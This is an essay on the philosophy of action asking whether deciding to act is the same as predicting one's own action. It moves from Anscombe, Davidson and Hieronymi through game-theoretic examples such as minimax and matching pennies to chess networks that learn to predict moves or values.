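One difficulty is that we correct a mistaken intention differently from a mistaken belief. Anscombe imagines a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and records what he buys. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the detective should correct the record. But if the man's own list says "butter", changing it to "margarine" doesn't correct his mistake. The list and the record may contain the same words, but the list is meant to guide the shopping and the record to describe it. Setiya and Velleman can reply that some beliefs both describe an action and help to bring it about. This answers the objection only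 if anyone who intends to do something believes that they will do it.

Davidson gave a well-known counterexample in his 1978 essay *Intending*. A man presses hard as he writes on a page because he wants to make ten legible carbon copies. He isn't at all confident that the pressure is reaching the last sheet, but if he does produce ten copies, he does so intentionally. Suppose he thinks he has a 30 per cent chance of success if he presses hard and no chance if he doesn't. It makes sense for him to press hard with the aim of making ten copies, but he would not predict that he will make them.

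It is wrong to reply that the copier intends only to *try*, because he would regard a blank tenth sheet as a failure even though he had tried. Setiya has a better reply, which is that a person who acts intentionally must be doing *something* that they believe they are doing. The copier believes that he is pressing hard on the page, even if he has doubts about the copies. But this connects intention to belief only for the part of the action that he is sure he can perform. For the part he cares about, he has a goal and a 30 per cent forecast, which are obviously different.

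A defender of the identity reading could restrict it to actions that are fully under the person's control. Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction* discusses a case from Berislav Marušić that is a problem even for this version. A woman is thinking about running a marathon, which would take months of training, and she has kept about 30 per cent of her past resolutions to exercise. If deciding to run is predicting that she will run, it seems she can decide to run only by believing something that is probably false, given her evidence. Yet people often sincerely resolve to do difficult things.

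Vavova compares her with someone whose only obstacle is a lottery for places in the race, with a 30 per cent chance of winning. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both runners. But keeping up the training is up to the woman, whereas nobody can decide to win a lottery. Vavova thinks the woman would be wrong to treat her own resolve like a lottery draw. Her record is still relevant. A smoker who knows how often people fail to give up can arrange support, or avoid trying during a stressful month.

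Marušić thinks that the woman may rationally believe she will succeed, because success is up to her. That would preserve the identity reading, but only if she may believe something about herself that she would reject about another runner with the same record. It seems simpler to say that she has decided to run and isn't sure that she will.

### Whether I will and whether to

Hieronymi distinguishes predicting from deciding by the question each answers. A tennis player may predict that she will lose a match because her opponent is better, or she may decide to lose it because someone has bribed her. She expects to lose in both cases, but her opponent's skill is evidence about *whether she will* lose, while the bribe is a reason that bears on *whether to* lose. Anyone can ask the first question, but only she can settle the second by making a decision.

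Hieronymi supports this with the case of a volunteer who lets neuroscientists put a chip in his brain. They tell him they will use it to make him go for a walk at lunchtime, and he believes them. His prediction won't make him walk. For him to walk intentionally, the scientists have to make him *decide* to walk, and he will decide for reasons such as wanting some air. Knowing that he will make this decision is still not the same as making it.

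She doesn't conclude that people have to set their predictions aside to decide. Suppose a woman trusts her best friend's judgement, and the friend is sure the woman will adopt a child. The woman can say "Yes, I know I will" while still working out whether to, because she doesn't yet see the reasons the way her friend expects her to. As she comes to see them, her confidence in the prediction will probably grow. This is a counterexample to the weak thesis, since she is certain what she will choose and is still choosing. It also counts against the identity reading, because she predicts her choice before she makes it.

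A defender of the claim that "to decide is to predict" could say that the prediction has to come from the person's own deliberation, not from a friend. Hieronymi agrees that a decision leaves a person with a view of their own future, based on their reasons for acting. But then the claim means only that deciding normally gives people an expectation about what they will do, not that they decide by weighing evidence about it, as they would when forecasting someone else's choice.

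Predictions and decisions can also conflict. Professor Procrastinate, a familiar character in this literature, believes that he ought to write a review but predicts that he won't. Suppose that agreeing to write the review and finishing it is worth 10, agreeing and failing to finish is worth −10, and declining is worth 0. If he thinks he would fail to finish with 90 per cent probability, agreeing has an expected value of 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 10 = −8, so he should decline. Here his credence about his own conduct helps him decide. Levi could accept this, because the credence concerns a later choice and not the one Procrastinate is making now.

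But suppose he has already accepted and is at his desk on the last evening. "I probably won't write it" is now a poor reason not to write it. Hieronymi discusses a similar case from Stephen White, in which Pierre knows he is bad at keeping secrets. He reveals a friend's secret to impress some popular people, reasoning that he would have told somebody eventually. In another version, he reveals it now to someone harmless because he fears he would otherwise let it out when it would do more damage. Both versions of Pierre use the same prediction, but only the second seems acceptable. According to Hieronymi, the first Pierre gives weight to benefits that he thinks should not count against his friend's trust, and the prediction doesn't change that.

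Hieronymi also describes two kinds of self-deception that she finds in Jean-Paul Sartre's work. In the first, a person treats a prediction about their own action as if it settled the matter without any decision from them. In the second, a gambler who has resolved to stop treats his resolution as a fact about the future, although he will have to keep to it each time he passes a casino.

### Predictions that make themselves true

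A person's prediction sometimes affects whether they act. *On decision-prediction fixed points*, a forum post about the theory of artificial agents, argues that an agent which predicts itself well enough has in effect made a decision. One of its examples is self-confidence. People who think they can improve will work at it and get better, while those who think they can't will give up and get worse, so either belief comes true. The post concludes that such beliefs are sometimes arbitrary, so people should choose the most productive ones.

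Suppose a singer will perform well with probability 0.8 if her credence that she will is above a half, and with probability 0.2 if it is below. Credences of 0.8 and 0.2 are then both accurate, and each has an expected score of −0.50 under the logarithmic rule. If she could choose between them, she would choose 0.8 because she wants to sing well. So even here, where predicting and acting are as close as they could be, she needs her goal to choose between two equally accurate credences.

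The belief that leads to the best outcome may be false. Suppose that a smoker has a 30 per cent chance of giving up if he is confident that he will, and a 10 per cent chance if he isn't. A credence of 0.9 would triple his chances but still be much too high. The only accurate credence is 0.1. Wanting to give up therefore gives him a reason to be overconfident, even though this would make his prediction less accurate. Besides, Hieronymi thinks it is impossible to believe something at will just because the belief would be useful.

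The post also appeals to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Roughly, if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, then it is true", then it can prove the statement. The theorem doesn't show that the singer must believe she will sing well, because believing something isn't the same as having a proof of it. If the theorem applied to her beliefs, it would apply to her pessimism too, and she would have to believe both that she will sing well and that she won't. The post acknowledges that such reasoning can lead to contradictory beliefs.

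The post's boldest claim is that weakness of will is a failure to predict oneself. One reader objected that people can know exactly what they will do and still wish they would do something else. The student who went to the pub could have predicted the whole evening correctly. The poster replied that an agent with the correct decision procedure would choose the best option, so predicting its behaviour would lead to the best decision. That is true of such an agent by definition, just as an ideal chess player by definition predicts the best move, but it doesn't explain what the student is doing.

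### Plans that depend on other plans

The dispute came up again in December 2025, after *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (Yudkowsky, 2025) described a trick for getting out of bed. You picture yourself getting up in a few moments, make that image your plan for your next movements, and let it happen. Some readers wondered whether the trick was inspired by active inference, which treats goals as expectations. One hoped that Yudkowsky hadn't come to think that people only predict their actions and then watch them happen.

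Yudkowsky answered that he certainly hadn't. He said the human brain does reuse some of its predictive machinery to send control signals, but he considered this an accident of bad design. In his view, "Prediction and planning remain incredibly distinct as structures of cognitive work". He compared theories that add the two together in one equation to a town sign that lists elevation, population and founding year and then gives the total.

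The trick fits this distinction because the image of getting up is a goal, like the cold walker's expectation of warmth. Someone who has slept through the alarm every day this month can therefore still use the trick, and it may work even if she thought beforehand that it probably wouldn't.

One commenter partly disagreed with Yudkowsky, accepting that predicting and planning are separate for someone with only a few possible actions to consider, but not for someone writing a blog post, which could be any of an enormous number of strings of characters. The writer has to plan the post in pieces, such as whether to write for a reader like Alice or a reader like Bob, and whether to include a certain idea. To choose the reader, the writer needs to predict whether the idea will be in the post. But the writer also decides whether to include the idea, and that decision may depend on the reader.

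Suppose that the possible posts have these values:

| | With the idea | Without the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Written for Alice | 8 | 3 |
| Written for Bob | 2 | 6 |

If the writer's credence that the post will include the idea is x, writing for Alice is worth 8x + 3(1 − x) = 3 + 5x, and writing for Bob is worth 2x + 6(1 − x) = 6 − 4x. Alice is the better choice if x is above 1/3. So a writer who expects to include the idea will write for Alice and then have good reason to include it, which makes the prediction come true. Expecting to leave the idea out is self-fulfilling in the same way, because the writer will write for Bob and then have good reason to leave it out.

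This is a better answer to Spohn than any of the replies about idle credences, because the writer can't evaluate one part of the plan without estimating what they will do about another. With only four possible posts, they could avoid the estimate by comparing all four and choosing the one worth 8. With 40 yes-or-no decisions there are more than a trillion combinations, so they have to forecast some of the decisions while they work on the rest. Levi could still say that they have no use for a credence about the decision they are currently working on, but they may be forecasting that decision again a minute later.

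The commenter describes switching between asking "shall I include this?" and "am I likely to include this?", and thinks that any intelligent planner might have to do so. That makes it hard to separate predicting from planning in practice. But the writer still has to know which question they are asking. Someone who wanted only to predict the post correctly would be equally satisfied with the version for Alice and the version for Bob, although one is worth 8 and the other 6. To find the better post, the writer has to ask whether to include the idea, rather than whether it will appear.

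## Predicting an opponent's reply and valuing one's own move

The blogger had to forecast their own later decisions. A player in a game also has to consider the decisions of an opponent, who may be trying to make the player's plans fail. Choosing and predicting look especially alike in games because a player can hardly judge a move without considering the opponent's reply.

Suppose Nora makes one move, Omar makes one reply, and the game ends. His two possible replies leave her with 5 points or 1 if she plays A, and 3 or 2 if she plays B. Her gain is his loss, so he wants her to get as few points as possible.

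| Nora's move | Points if Omar replies badly | Points if Omar replies well |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 2 |

If Omar never makes a mistake, A is worth 1 and B is worth 2, so Nora should play B. But if she thinks he makes a mistake after A three times in four, A is worth 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 = 4. B is worth at most 3, so she should play A.

The value of Nora's move therefore depends on her forecast of Omar's reply. If her credence that he will make a mistake is e after A and f after B, then A is worth 1 + 4e and B is worth 2 + f, so A is better when e is above (1 + f) / 4. This threshold is 1/4 if he always answers B correctly and 1/2 if he always gets it wrong. Nora can choose A on a rough forecast if she is confident that e is more than 1/2.

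### One calculation for both players

The calculation for a perfect opponent, called minimax, assumes that each player takes the option that is best for them, given that the other player will do the same. McAllester (2020), in *What About alpha-beta?*, credits Claude Shannon with describing the first chess program of this kind in 1950. In McAllester's version, one function finds the highest value among a player's own moves, another finds the lowest value among the opponent's replies, and each calls the other.

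A single function can both predict the opponent's reply and value one's own move, if it scores every ending from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. After A, Omar's replies are worth −5 and −1 to him. He takes −1, so A is worth 1 to Nora. After B, his replies are worth −3 and −2. He takes −2, so B is worth 2 to her, and she chooses B. The program applies the same rule, "take the highest number", on both turns, so it predicts Omar's reply by choosing for him and has no separate part for predicting it.

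This is a good reason to think that predicting a reply and valuing a move are the same kind of thing. Both are also estimates that can be wrong. A chess program usually can't search to the end of the game, so it has to estimate how good the positions are where it stops. A bad estimate there can cause errors in both its prediction of the opponent's reply and its valuation of its own move.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an article on reasoning about agents smarter than oneself, argues that if you knew exactly where Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov, would move, you could play at least as well by making those moves yourself. The defender of prediction in *LINK* made a similar argument about a program that could predict what someone would type.

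But copying a weak player's moves means copying the blunders too. If Nora can foresee Omar's mistakes, she does much better by playing A and letting him make them. To see that, she has to know both how likely his replies are and what each is worth to her.

This difference is hard to see in minimax because minimax derives its prediction from the values. It predicts that Omar will leave Nora with 1 point after A because 1 is less than 5. Nora couldn't learn from any ranking of the endings that he goes wrong three times in four. She has to learn that from his past games, or perhaps from seeing that he is tired or short of time.

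### What Nora can observe and what she has to decide

After Nora plays A, she sees how Omar replies. If they play a hundred such games, she can check whether he makes a mistake in about 75 of them. She can't observe the value of 4 directly, because each game gives her either 5 or 1. She could average her results, but that would give her the value of A only if points are all she cares about.

Suppose she needs 2 more points to win a match and cares only about winning it. If winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, then A is worth 0.75 and B is worth 1. She should therefore play B, even though her forecast of Omar's replies hasn't changed.

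A move's value can also depend on what the player will do later. Suppose that after Omar's mistake, Nora gets the 5 points only if she finds a difficult follow-up, and otherwise gets nothing. If she thinks she would find it 40 per cent of the time, the mistake is worth 2 to her on average. A is then worth 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.75, and B is better. Minimax would still use the 5, because it assumes that Nora will play perfectly too. In a long game, valuing a move therefore involves forecasting one's own later choices. Nora can improve her later choices by practising, but she has much less control over Omar's.

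The value that minimax gives B is also a guarantee rather than an ordinary forecast. Nora will get at least 2 points from B whatever Omar does, even if she thinks he is a hopeless player who will probably let her have 3. A cautious player could choose B for this reason without any opinion about how Omar will reply.

Alpha-beta pruning, a shortcut chess programs have used for decades, also works without a full prediction. Suppose a program has found that B is worth 2 and starts to examine A. The first reply it examines leaves Nora with 1 point. A can't be worth more than 1 against a perfect opponent, so the program drops it without examining the other reply. It hasn't worked out which reply Omar would choose, since the other might have been even worse for Nora.

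McAllester explains that the smallest possible search of this kind combines one strategy for each player, where a strategy includes a response to every move the other player might make. Nora's strategy is to play B, which guarantees her at least 2. Omar's strategy is to hold her to 1 if she plays A and to 2 if she plays B, which guarantees that she gets no more than 2. Together these strategies cover three of the four endings, so the program can find the right move against a perfect opponent without examining the fourth, where Nora would get 5.

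### Finding a plan and beating an opponent

Another argument for a difference in kind comes from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems take to solve. Suppose a camper wants to know whether she can pack things worth at least 50 to her in a rucksack that holds 10 kilos. Finding a suitable set of things may take a long time, but she can check a proposed list by adding up the weights and values. This problem belongs to a class called NP, which contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Such questions have the form "Is there a plan that works?"

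A question about a game has a more complicated form. Does Nora have a move such that, whatever Omar replies, she has another move, and so on until she wins? Many questions of this kind belong to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length.

The short game with Omar illustrates both forms. There is a move and a reply that together leave Nora with 5 points, since she can play A and he can cooperate. There is also a move that leaves her with at least 2 points after *every* reply, but that move is B.

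In a longer game, a list of Nora's moves would not prove that she can win, because she needs an answer to each of Omar's replies. If he has two replies on each of 20 turns, her full plan has more than a million branches. A computer can explore them one at a time and reuse the same memory, so it may need a lot of time but not much memory. It can also solve the camper's problem this way, by trying every possible list in turn, so PSPACE includes everything in NP. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is the larger class, but this is a conjecture. So is the better-known claim that some problems in NP have no fast solution, which was still unsettled in December 2026 according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*

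The comparison suggests that planning against an opponent is a different sort of task from planning without one, but even without an opponent, there may be no short proof that a plan is the *best* one. In March 2003, as Eurasia Review recounts, Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long on a mathematical map. Anyone with the data could check its length, but proving that no route was shorter took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by one computer. Similarly, it is much easier for the camper to check that a list is worth 50 than to check that no other list is worth more.

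A more serious problem for the argument is that chance can take the opponent's place. Suppose the camper makes a long series of decisions, the weather changes after each one, and she wants to know whether any plan gives her at least a 60 per cent chance of reaching the summit. Problems of this kind can be as hard as any in PSPACE, although the weather isn't trying to stop her. They are hard because her plan has to cover so many ways the weather could change.

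The comparison also doesn't separate predicting a reply from valuing a move, because both are parts of the same PSPACE calculation. A program can't find a perfect opponent's reply without valuing the positions that follow it, and it can't value its own move without finding that reply. The argument does show how much computation an opponent can add to a choice.

Unlike the weather, Omar's replies depend on what would hurt Nora. He will probably take a piece if she leaves it undefended and he notices, but rain is no more likely when she forgets her waterproof jacket.

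### Knowing who will win without knowing the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a weaker grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell their levels apart from their moves. To guess either player's next move, he would look for the best move he could find, so he would make the same guess for both in any given position. Yet he expects Kasparov to win. Similarly, a visitor to a strange city can't predict each turn a friend will take on the way to the airport, but can confidently predict that the friend will get them there.

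These forecasts rely on knowing what the other person wants. If Kasparov decided to lose, his skill would make a loss just as predictable.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* develops the point with an imaginary program, RandomBlue. You give a probability for each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue chooses its move at random using your probabilities. If you know nothing about chess and Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, you might give each a probability of 5 per cent, and RandomBlue would then be equally likely to make any of them. Your forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both programs, but you should expect to do much better against RandomBlue.

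The difference also affects how you should react to a surprise. Suppose you think Deep Blue will play one of two moves, one that looks strong and one that looks like a blunder. You think there is a 10 per cent chance that the second move is brilliant, and you are sure that Deep Blue will play it only if it is, so you give the moves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. You put your chance of winning at 10 per cent after the first move. After the second, you put it at 2 per cent if the move is brilliant and 60 per cent if it is a blunder.

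If Deep Blue makes the surprising move, your chance of winning falls to 2 per cent, because the move must be brilliant. If RandomBlue makes the same move instead, and Deep Blue plays the rest of the game, your chance rises to 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 2 = 54.2 per cent. Before either program moves, your chance of winning is 9.2 per cent if Deep Blue chooses the move and about 14.4 per cent if RandomBlue does.

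So your move can be worth more against one opponent than another, even if both have the same probability of making each reply. Arbital points out that this happens only because you can't work out all the consequences of every move. If you could, you would already know whether the surprising move was brilliant, and you would learn nothing about its quality from seeing Deep Blue play it.

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that we can't calculate a pinball's path but know it will end up in the hole at the bottom. Another answered that if we know the probability of each bounce, we can work out that the ball will reach the bottom. But our probabilities for Kasparov's individual moves don't tell us that he will win, and we also need to know that he is trying to. RandomBlue supports this answer, since its moves have the same probabilities as Kasparov's but it isn't trying to do anything.

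A third reader compared Kasparov to a thermostat set to 20 degrees. We can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on things like the weather and the number of people inside. But the thermostat makes no predictions, so being able to predict Kasparov's results doesn't show that his choices are predictions.

Yampolskiy (2019) argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions that a smarter-than-human system will take to achieve its objectives. This still allows for occasional correct predictions. Even a beginner may predict a grandmaster's move when only one is sensible, such as recapturing a queen. Arbital also restricts its principle to domains too complicated for perfect play, which excludes noughts and crosses. A reader of the Arbital article observed that somebody with enough time could work through Deep Blue's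 calculations on paper and get every move right.

Knowing who will win also helps little in choosing a move. Mr. G may be as sure as Yudkowsky that Kasparov will win, but he still has to compare his own moves, and he will probably lose whichever one he makes.

### When the opponent predicts back

So far, Omar has responded to Nora's move after seeing it. In the game of matching pennies, they each show heads or tails at the same moment. Nora wins 1 from Omar if the coins match, and he wins 1 from her if they don't. If her credence that he will show heads is q, her two options are worth:

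Heads: q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

Tails: (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q

If q is 0.7, heads is worth 0.4 and tails is worth −0.4, so Nora should show heads and expect a gain. But if Omar can foresee this, he will show tails and she will lose.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others. Matching pennies has only one, in which both players show heads with probability 1/2. Both of Nora's options are then worth 0. Even if she knows Omar's strategy perfectly, when she shows heads she doesn't predict a gain over showing tails, or over what she expected before she decided.

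This resembles the shopper's choice between identical cans of soup, except that the shopper can take the left-hand can every week without losing anything. If Nora shows heads every time, Omar will notice and start to win. She has a good reason to toss her coin, because that stops him from predicting her. But if Omar is playing at random, tossing the coin is worth no more in the present round than showing heads.

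A rational player can choose at random only if the options are exactly tied. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, show how easily this condition can fail. In their version of the game, Nora buys Omar a coke if she shows heads and he shows tails, and a bag of chips if she shows tails and he shows heads. He buys her an ice cream if both coins show heads and a milkshake if both show tails. Neither knows how much the other likes each prize.

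Suppose they play once a day, and for ten days Omar has alternated between tails and heads, ending with heads. Nora predicts tails and decides to show tails. If Omar is good at predicting her, he will foresee this and show heads, which makes her prediction false. The same problem arises whenever a prediction makes either player choose a definite move. Both can therefore predict well only if at least one of them intends to choose at random.

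Suppose Omar has concluded from the first ten days that Nora will show heads with probability 0.127. If we ignore what he gives up when he loses, showing tails is worth 0.127 times the value of a coke to him, and showing heads is worth 0.873 times the value of the chips. These are equal only if he values the coke 0.873 / 0.127, or about 6.874, times as much as the chips. The first ten days could have gone in only finitely many ways, so he could have reached only finitely many forecasts. If his tastes could be any numbers in some range, the chance that they exactly fit one of these forecasts is zero.

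Foster and Young prove that in some games of this kind, at least one player will almost certainly never learn to predict the other, even approximately. This holds whatever the players' initial beliefs and learning rules, and however far ahead they look. The proof assumes that the game goes on forever, that both players maximise exactly, and that each knows only their own payoffs, which are drawn once at random from a continuous range. Some learning rules lead players to show heads and tails about equally often in the long run, and an observer can predict those frequencies even though the players can't predict each other's next move.

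### Learning to predict a rational opponent

Players can have similar trouble when they know each other's payoffs. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer published an encouraging result about games that the same players repeat forever. If each player starts by giving some probability, however small, to the strategy the other is actually using, and both maximise expected value, they will learn to predict each other, and their play will come to resemble a Nash equilibrium. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, asked whether players could meet the first condition simply by being cautious and taking a wide range of strategies seriously.

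A draft of the paper, Nachbar (1996), uses the game of matching pennies to illustrate the difficulty. Suppose Nora and Omar each think that the other must be using one of three strategies: always heads, always tails, or a coin toss every time. Each can then learn to predict any of the three. If Omar always shows heads, for example, Nora will become more and more confident that he will do so again.

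But neither player will want to use any of these strategies, because none of them takes advantage of what the player learns. Suppose Nora and Omar give each strategy a probability of one third, and both show heads in the first round. Nora rules out "always tails". Her credence in "always heads" rises to 2/3, so she thinks Omar will show heads next time with a probability of 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. Showing heads again is worth 5/6 − 1/6 = 2/3 to her. Omar forms the same belief about her, so he shows tails and wins.

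Nora has now seen one head and one tail, so she rules out "always heads" too. She is certain that Omar is tossing a fair coin, so she thinks her options are equally good. If she keeps showing heads, Omar becomes increasingly sure that she always will, and he shows tails every time, so Nora loses every round. Even after a hundred tails in a row, she remains certain that he is tossing a fair coin, because no other strategy she considered could have produced what she has seen.

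Both players maximised expected value given their beliefs and updated those beliefs correctly. Nora's mistake was not considering the strategy Omar used, which was to respond to her first move. Omar also hadn't considered that Nora would respond to his first move, but his forecasts were accurate by luck.

A longer list of strategies would not solve the problem. In matching pennies, for any strategy of Nora's that doesn't involve chance, Omar has one that beats it in every round. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, calls such a strategy an "evil twin". If Nora could learn to predict the evil twin, she would eventually see that she was losing and change what she was doing. So if her strategy is the best one given her beliefs, those beliefs must prevent her from learning to predict its evil twin.

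Nachbar assumes that the players' lists are neutral. This means, among other things, that a list with a given strategy also includes the version that swaps heads and tails, and that the same standards apply to both players. If the lists are neutral and Nora's best strategy is on Omar's list, then its evil twin is on hers. But if she can learn to predict every strategy on her list, the evil twin can't be on it. So, roughly, if both players have neutral lists and can learn to predict every strategy on them, each will choose a strategy that the other was certain they wouldn't use.

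Listing every possible strategy doesn't help either, since nobody can learn to predict them all. Whatever method Nora uses to forecast Omar's next move, he could show heads whenever her forecast gives heads a probability of a half or less, and tails otherwise. Her probabilities would then be wrong by at least a half in every round.

Nachbar's result applies to two-player games that go on forever, in which players care less about later payoffs and no action is always at least as good as the others. In matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, it holds however patient the players are, but in some other games it holds only if they are impatient enough. The 2003 paper extends it to players who only approximately maximise and may choose at random. Players can predict and maximise at once, as they do in a Nash equilibrium, but Nachbar claims that caution alone doesn't ensure that they will reach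 one.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gets around the result by dropping Nachbar's requirement that a list of strategies that includes one involving chance must also include a version that doesn't. Its learning agents use an "oracle", an idealised source of answers that can influence their estimates enough to make the two moves in matching pennies exactly equal in value. The agents can then learn to predict each other in this game while still acting rationally, but only because neither expects to gain by choosing one move over the other.

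### Teaching an opponent

A player who can predict an opponent's next move doesn't always do best by choosing the best response to it. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (2015) argues that in many games, players have no incentive to learn in a rational but short-sighted way if their opponents do. An invented game shows one reason. In each cell, the first number is Nora's payoff and the second is Omar's.

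| | Omar goes left | Omar goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Nora goes up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Nora goes down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Suppose they play many times, and Omar always expects Nora to repeat her last move. In any single round, going up is worth 1 more to her than going down, whatever he does. But if she always goes up, he will go left and she will get 2 each time, while if she always goes down, he will go right and she will get 3. Even when she predicts his next move correctly, going down earns her less in that round, but it is the better policy because it changes what he does later. To value a move properly, she has to include its effect on his future replies.

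### Predicting every reply and still losing

In *Winning Without Observing Payoffs*, Blum and Dutz (2024) describe a player who predicts an opponent perfectly and never wins. The game is rock-paper-scissors with three extra shapes, here called X, Y and Z. The player sees the opponent's shape each round but never learns who won, and has to guess the rules. The opponent knows the rules and always makes a shape that beats the player's last one. If several shapes beat it, the opponent picks the first in a fixed order.

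The player thinks that X works just like paper, Y like rock and Z like scissors. In fact X only ties with rock, Y loses to scissors and Z loses to paper. The game goes like this, and then the same three rounds repeat:

| Round | Opponent's shape | Player's shape | Result the player expects | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | X | Win | Tie |
| 2 | Scissors | Y | Win | Loss |
| 3 | Paper | Z | Win | Loss |

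The player correctly predicts that the opponent will answer X with scissors, because scissors beats X under both the real rules and the imagined ones. The player also predicts the other two replies correctly, for the same reason, but believes that they are winning every round when they are losing two in three and tying the other. Blum and Dutz add that in larger games of this type, the share of rounds lost can be made arbitrarily close to 100%.

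The player could have won the first round by making paper instead of X. Under the imagined rules, paper and X were equally good against rock, and the opponent's later moves did not reveal the mistake.

Someone who thinks that choosing is predicting could point out that the player did make a false prediction, namely that X would beat rock. The example therefore shows only that correct predictions of an opponent's replies are not enough to value one's own moves, not that somebody with no false beliefs can choose badly. It also depends on hiding the results from the player, who would have known that something was wrong after seeing even the first one.

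Blum and Dutz describe an earlier method, called Copycat, that avoids heavy losses without the player knowing the rules or what any shape is worth. It works in games that treat both players alike and in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The player tries to play X against the opponent's rock about as often as the opponent plays X against the player's rock, and does the same for every other pair of shapes. The wins and losses then roughly cancel out, so the player's average result approaches a tie.

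Against an opponent who always responds to the last move with a shape that beats it, the player can do much better than tie. Over the first seven rounds, they make each of the six shapes once and write down the opponent's next shape. From the eighth round on, they use these notes to find the opponent's next shape and make one that beats it. Blum and Dutz prove that the player then wins every round, provided that every shape beats at least one other and loses to at least one other. The player still never sees a result, but they can learn what beats each shape from the opponent's replies, because the opponent knows the rules and is trying to win.

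## Chess programs that predict moves, predict values or search

Researchers have since tested, without intending to, two claims about chess from the 2013 forum exchange. One participant held that an ideal predictor of the best next move would be the strongest possible player. Another answered that a program trained to predict a chess master's moves would play only as well as the master if its predictions were perfect, and worse otherwise. At the time, every strong chess program searched through possible continuations. Neural networks can now play well by prediction alone, but how well they play depends on what they learn to predict.

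### Three training targets

A network learns chess from positions that come with an answer. The answer can be the move that some player made, the value of the position, or the value of every legal move. Value here means the chance of winning, as estimated by an engine (a strong chess program). Suppose White has only three legal moves, and ignore draws:

| White's move | White's chance of winning | Club players who choose it |
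|---|---|---|
| Rook move | 70% | 15% |
| Queen check | 68% | 25% |
| Pawn capture | 10% | 60% |

A network that learns from the engine's moves gets the answer "rook move", while one that learns from club players' games usually gets "pawn capture". A network that learns the value of positions gets 70 per cent, because White can play the rook move. One that learns the value of moves gets all three percentages.

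Any of these networks can play a game. A move predictor plays the move it rates most probable. A move-value predictor estimates the value of every legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate. A position-value predictor looks at the position after each legal move, with Black to play, and estimates Black's chance of winning. It then plays the move that makes this chance lowest, which here is the rook move, at 30 per cent.

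The answer "rook move" contains the least information. The network can't learn from it that the queen check would lower White's chance of winning by only 2 percentage points, while the pawn capture would lower it by 60.

### Learning from an engine's estimates

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) compared all three targets in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took 10 million games that people had played on Lichess, a chess site, and used Stockfish to estimate the value of each position and each legal move, allowing a twentieth of a second per estimate. This produced about 530 million position values and 15.3 billion move values, which would have taken more than 24 years to compute one at a time.

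They measured playing strength by Elo rating. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 per cent against them, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91 per cent. For the comparison, they trained small networks on a million of the games:

| Training target | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's best move | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
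| Value of each move | 83.3% | 63.0% | +492 | +252 |
| Value of the position | 77.5% | 58.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Stockfish's move | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |

The move-value predictor did best partly because it had more training examples. A million games contain about 55 million positions but 1.6 billion legal moves. When each network learned from 40 million examples, the two value predictors were about equally strong, and both were far stronger than the move predictor. Ruoss and colleagues suspected that the move predictor would largely catch up if it were trained on the engine's ratings of all the moves instead of only its top choice.

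A later result fits this suspicion. For *Chessformer* (2026), Monroe, Eilender and colleagues trained a network on games that the open-source program Leela Chess Zero had played against itself. Leela's search visits promising moves more often than others. Its move predictor learns to predict the share of visits each move received, and its value predictor learns to predict the results of the games (*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, 2025). On the same rating scale, their network reached 2374 by predicting moves and 2466 by predicting values, compared with 2299 for the best network from 2024. The move predictor also needed less than a fiftieth of the 2024 network's computation. But the network's design had changed too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training target.

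The ranking of the prediction targets can also change. In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025), a plain move predictor was stronger than a position-value predictor in both reported comparisons, by 47 and 389 points. A network that learned to predict both the next move and later ones was 653 points stronger than the plain move predictor.

The largest network that Ruoss and colleagues trained learned move values from all 10 million games. It solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.3 per cent of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it can't have solved most of them from memory. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Against other programs it reached only 2299, while Stockfish reached 2711 with the same time per move as when it produced the training data. By the usual rating formula, the network should score about 9 points in 100 games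 against Stockfish.

Ruoss and colleagues describe the 2895 rating as grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" in *Beyond Search-Imitation* because online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings and nobody has tested these networks in slow games.

### Is the best predictor the strongest player?

A player who always makes the move that would be best against a perfect opponent will never lose from a position that isn't already lost. In that sense the forum claim is true of an ideal predictor, but a player who exploits mistakes, as Nora did with Omar, might beat weak opponents more often.

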